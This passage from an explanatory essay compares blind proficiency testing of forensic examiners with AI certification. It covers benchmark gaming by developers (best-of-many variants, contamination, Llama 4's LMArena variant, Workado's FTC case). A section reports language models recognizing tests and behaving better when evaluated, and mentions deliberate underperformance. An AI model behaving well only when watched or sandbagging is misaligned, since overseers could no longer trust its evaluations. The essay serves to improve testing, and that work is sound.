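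This perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because 106 of the 143 comparisons between items from different guns were inconclusive and only 37 ended in a definite answer. By the rule of three, no errors in 37 answers shows only that the false positive rate among definite answers is below about 8%. Even that bound is too low, because many comparisons came from the same case and were not independent.

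### Do examiners hedge when they know?

Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* describes a 2025 paper by Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, with the Houston center's head, Peter Stout, and several colleagues. They found that three of the 11 examiners had worked out which samples were mock ones. When examiners knew a sample was mock, they were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive", which would raise a rate of 40%, for example, to about 57%. They have a reason to answer this way, since studies rarely count it as an error.

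Scurich and his coauthors also point to a gap between tests and casework. In a survey by Scurich, Garrett and Thompson (2022), firearms examiners reported that 20% of their casework calls were inconclusive, while the rate in some studies has been above 50%.

Part of that gap may come from the mix of matching and non-matching pairs rather than from being watched. In the FBI's firearms study, examiners gave no answer for 22% of matching bullets and 66% of non-matching ones. At those rates, they would give no answer for 51% of pairs in a test where a third match, but 31% in casework where four fifths do. The 20% figure also comes from examiners' own estimates rather than a count of their reports.

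Other researchers dispute the 2025 paper. Max Guyll, a psychologist at Arizona State University, told Undark that several issues prevent firm conclusions, but would not discuss them on the record. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, said that setting one laboratory's program against national studies was "comparing apples to oranges". Stout himself warned that the program, which was designed for quality control and had so few participants, might not represent the country's roughly 900 firearms examiners.

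A bigger problem is that examiners found out by accident, not through random assignment. They recognized a case because something about it was odd, and the same oddity could have affected the comparison. An old gun from the reference collection might be easy to recognize and also leave poor marks. Evidence that looks too clean, on the other hand, should be easier to compare, which would push the result the other way. With only three examiners, one unusually cautious person could also account for much of the difference. Houston could settle the matter by telling examiners in advance about a random half of its mock cases and comparing their answers on the two halves. This would take little extra work, since the laboratory already makes the cases.

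The editor of the journal that published the paper told Undark that the journal had opened an investigation because of concerns about the work. Undark reported no outcome, so the 43.5% figure should be treated as provisional. Itiel Dror, who had argued earlier that calling a comparison inconclusive needlessly is an error, wrote that the Houston data refute black-box studies as a whole, as researchers have run them so far. That conclusion is far too strong to draw from three examiners in one laboratory.

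Defenders of open studies have little evidence that examiners behave normally in them. Monson and colleagues, who ran the FBI study, explain that the rules protecting human research subjects required that participants know about it. They add that there is no empirical basis for assuming that volunteers perform better than other examiners. That is fair, but there is also no good basis for assuming that people perform the same when they know about a test.

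If examiners do hedge in tests, then in casework they give definite answers on some hard comparisons that they would avoid answering definitely in a test, so false identifications are probably more common than the published studies suggest. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on blind samples than on declared ones.

### How developers prepare for a test

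A developer has more ways than an examiner to raise a score without getting better at the job. The simplest is to test many versions and report the best. Suppose a company has 27 versions of a model, each of which would get 80% of all possible questions right, and tests each one on 500 questions. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

If the versions make their errors independently, the best of the 27 will score about two standard errors above the average, or 83.6%. On new questions it would fall back to 80%. A company that needs 83% to pass therefore has a good chance of passing without falsifying anything.

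Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. It is often accidental, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where people post test questions and answers. If a model has memorized the answers to a fraction c of the questions and gets a fraction p of the others right, its score is:

c + (1 − c) × p

A model that would otherwise score 70% on a test scores 76% if it has memorized the answers to 20% of the questions. A certifier can look for this contamination by comparing scores on old and new questions of similar difficulty. LiveCodeBench, a programming test that keeps adding new contest problems, made this comparison in 2024 and found that one DeepSeek model did much worse on problems published after August 2023, shortly before the model's release.

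A developer can also tune a special version for the test. In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported second place on LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. That ranking belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimized for conversation. The version that the public could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, so a certificate based on the first ranking would have covered a model that the public could not download. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, and changed the policy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, later found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch.

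### Workado's 98%

A developer can also advertise a score for uses far from the conditions that produced it. Workado advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from deceptive advertising, accused the company of lacking evidence for this. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the underlying model had been trained or tuned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text.

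Independent testing found the detector just 53% accurate on general-purpose content, according to the FTC. A coin toss would score 50% on a test with equal amounts of human and AI text. But the agency's longer analysis describes the 53% as the share of non-academic AI-generated text that the detector classified correctly. On that reading, the figure is the detector's sensitivity, and it missed nearly half of that AI text. Neither description gives the false positive rate, which matters most to a writer whose own work the detector wrongly flags as AI-generated.

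The commission approved a final order on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and it must keep that evidence. It also had to email customers about the settlement. The proposed order included a more unusual requirement that Workado describe the supporting evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. Workado did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop, and because it settled, no court tested the allegations.

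The order is a sensible minimum for any seller of AI, but it came after customers had relied on the claim. It also lets the company choose the test. A certifier could prevent this kind of mismatch by asking, before approval, what text customers will submit and requiring test results on that text.

Supplying the test data does not solve the problem if the developer still runs the test. Ofcom doubted that it could rely on developers' own tests on named datasets, partly because developers might process the data beforehand or the results afterward to improve the score. For instance, a developer who has the dataset could sharpen the blurred images first, or add a rule that corrects the mistakes the software made on its first attempt. The resulting score, though not fabricated, would not describe the product on sale.

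### Models that recognize tests

Some language models can detect that they are probably being tested, and a few state this in their output. Anthropic published a system card, or safety report, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to the card, such remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognizing a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes outside tests in which the model deceived less often when its reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation.

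Suppose a model recognizes 80% of test cases and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes to be real. The test will find a failure rate of:

0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%

If the model believes all its ordinary work is real, its failure rate in use is 1%, five times as high. The share of transcripts in which a model mentions a test is only a minimum estimate of how often it recognizes one, because it may not say so.

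Recognizing a test can affect some of a model's scores much more than others. A model can't solve a hard mathematics problem just because it knows it is being tested, though it could deliberately underperform. Scores for honesty or for refusing dangerous requests are more vulnerable because the model may be able to behave well or badly and choose according to the setting. Certifiers should therefore demand more evidence about whether a model recognizes the test when the test measures conduct than when it measures skill.

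### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to include blind samples in normal work, and Houston's laboratory has shown that this is feasible. Supplies for its firearms cases cost nothing, because it used its own guns and others that the police were going to destroy. Toxicology supplies cost the most, including about $29,000 for blood samples in 2018. Labor is a larger cost than supplies. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a program needs at least two full-time staff. Police cooperation is also essential.

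Time is a greater obstacle if the aim is to measure error rates. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, argues that Houston's program is on track to provide the data that courts need to judge whether a method is reliable. But showing a false positive rate below 1% takes about 300 definite answers on non-matching items without an error, and Houston collected only 37 for firearms in five and a half years. At that pace it would need about 45 years. Ten laboratories sharing results could do it in less than five. Neuman and colleagues want to work with other laboratories, partly to get a wider choice of guns.

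Blind testing should be easier with medical software. A hospital could add a few photographs with confirmed diagnoses to the normal queue each week, provided it keeps them out of patients' records. For language models, a tester could replay real user requests, which look natural, but this requires consent or careful removal of personal details. Requests that would reveal dangerous behavior are rare in ordinary traffic, so testers would still have to invent some.

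Whoever runs a blind test should check whether it was really blind. Houston does this with gift cards for its examiners. For a language model, a tester can mix test cases with real ones and ask the model, in a separate session, to pick out the tests. If the model does no better than chance, the score is more believable. If it does better, the tester should report separate results for the test cases it recognized and those it did not.

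Secret test sets are cheaper to run, and they work well when the developer hands over the software. NIST tests face recognition algorithms this way, on photographs that the developers never receive. Keeping a test secret is harder when a language model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can record every question during the first test. The tester then has to replace the questions regularly, which costs money and makes scores from different years harder to compare. Reusing some old questions in the next round helps show whether the new set is harder, as long as nobody has leaked them.

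Independent testing addresses the honesty problem that worried Ofcom, and it worked well for antibody tests in 2020. It is expensive when the test material is dangerous or illegal to hold. Testers also need the exact version on sale, as the Llama 4 episode shows, so the certifier should buy or download the product like any other customer and repeat part of the test.

Preregistration costs almost nothing. Before seeing any results, the developer files the version, the test, the measures and the pass mark with the certifier, as the makers of IDx-DR did with their targets and statistical methods. This prevents a company from changing the goal afterward, but not from running 27 private trials first and registering only the last. The certifier still needs a record of every trial, and should refuse approval if an unreported one turns up. Preregistration also cannot detect memorized questions or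 a model that recognizes the test, so it works best with secret test cases run by someone other than the developer.
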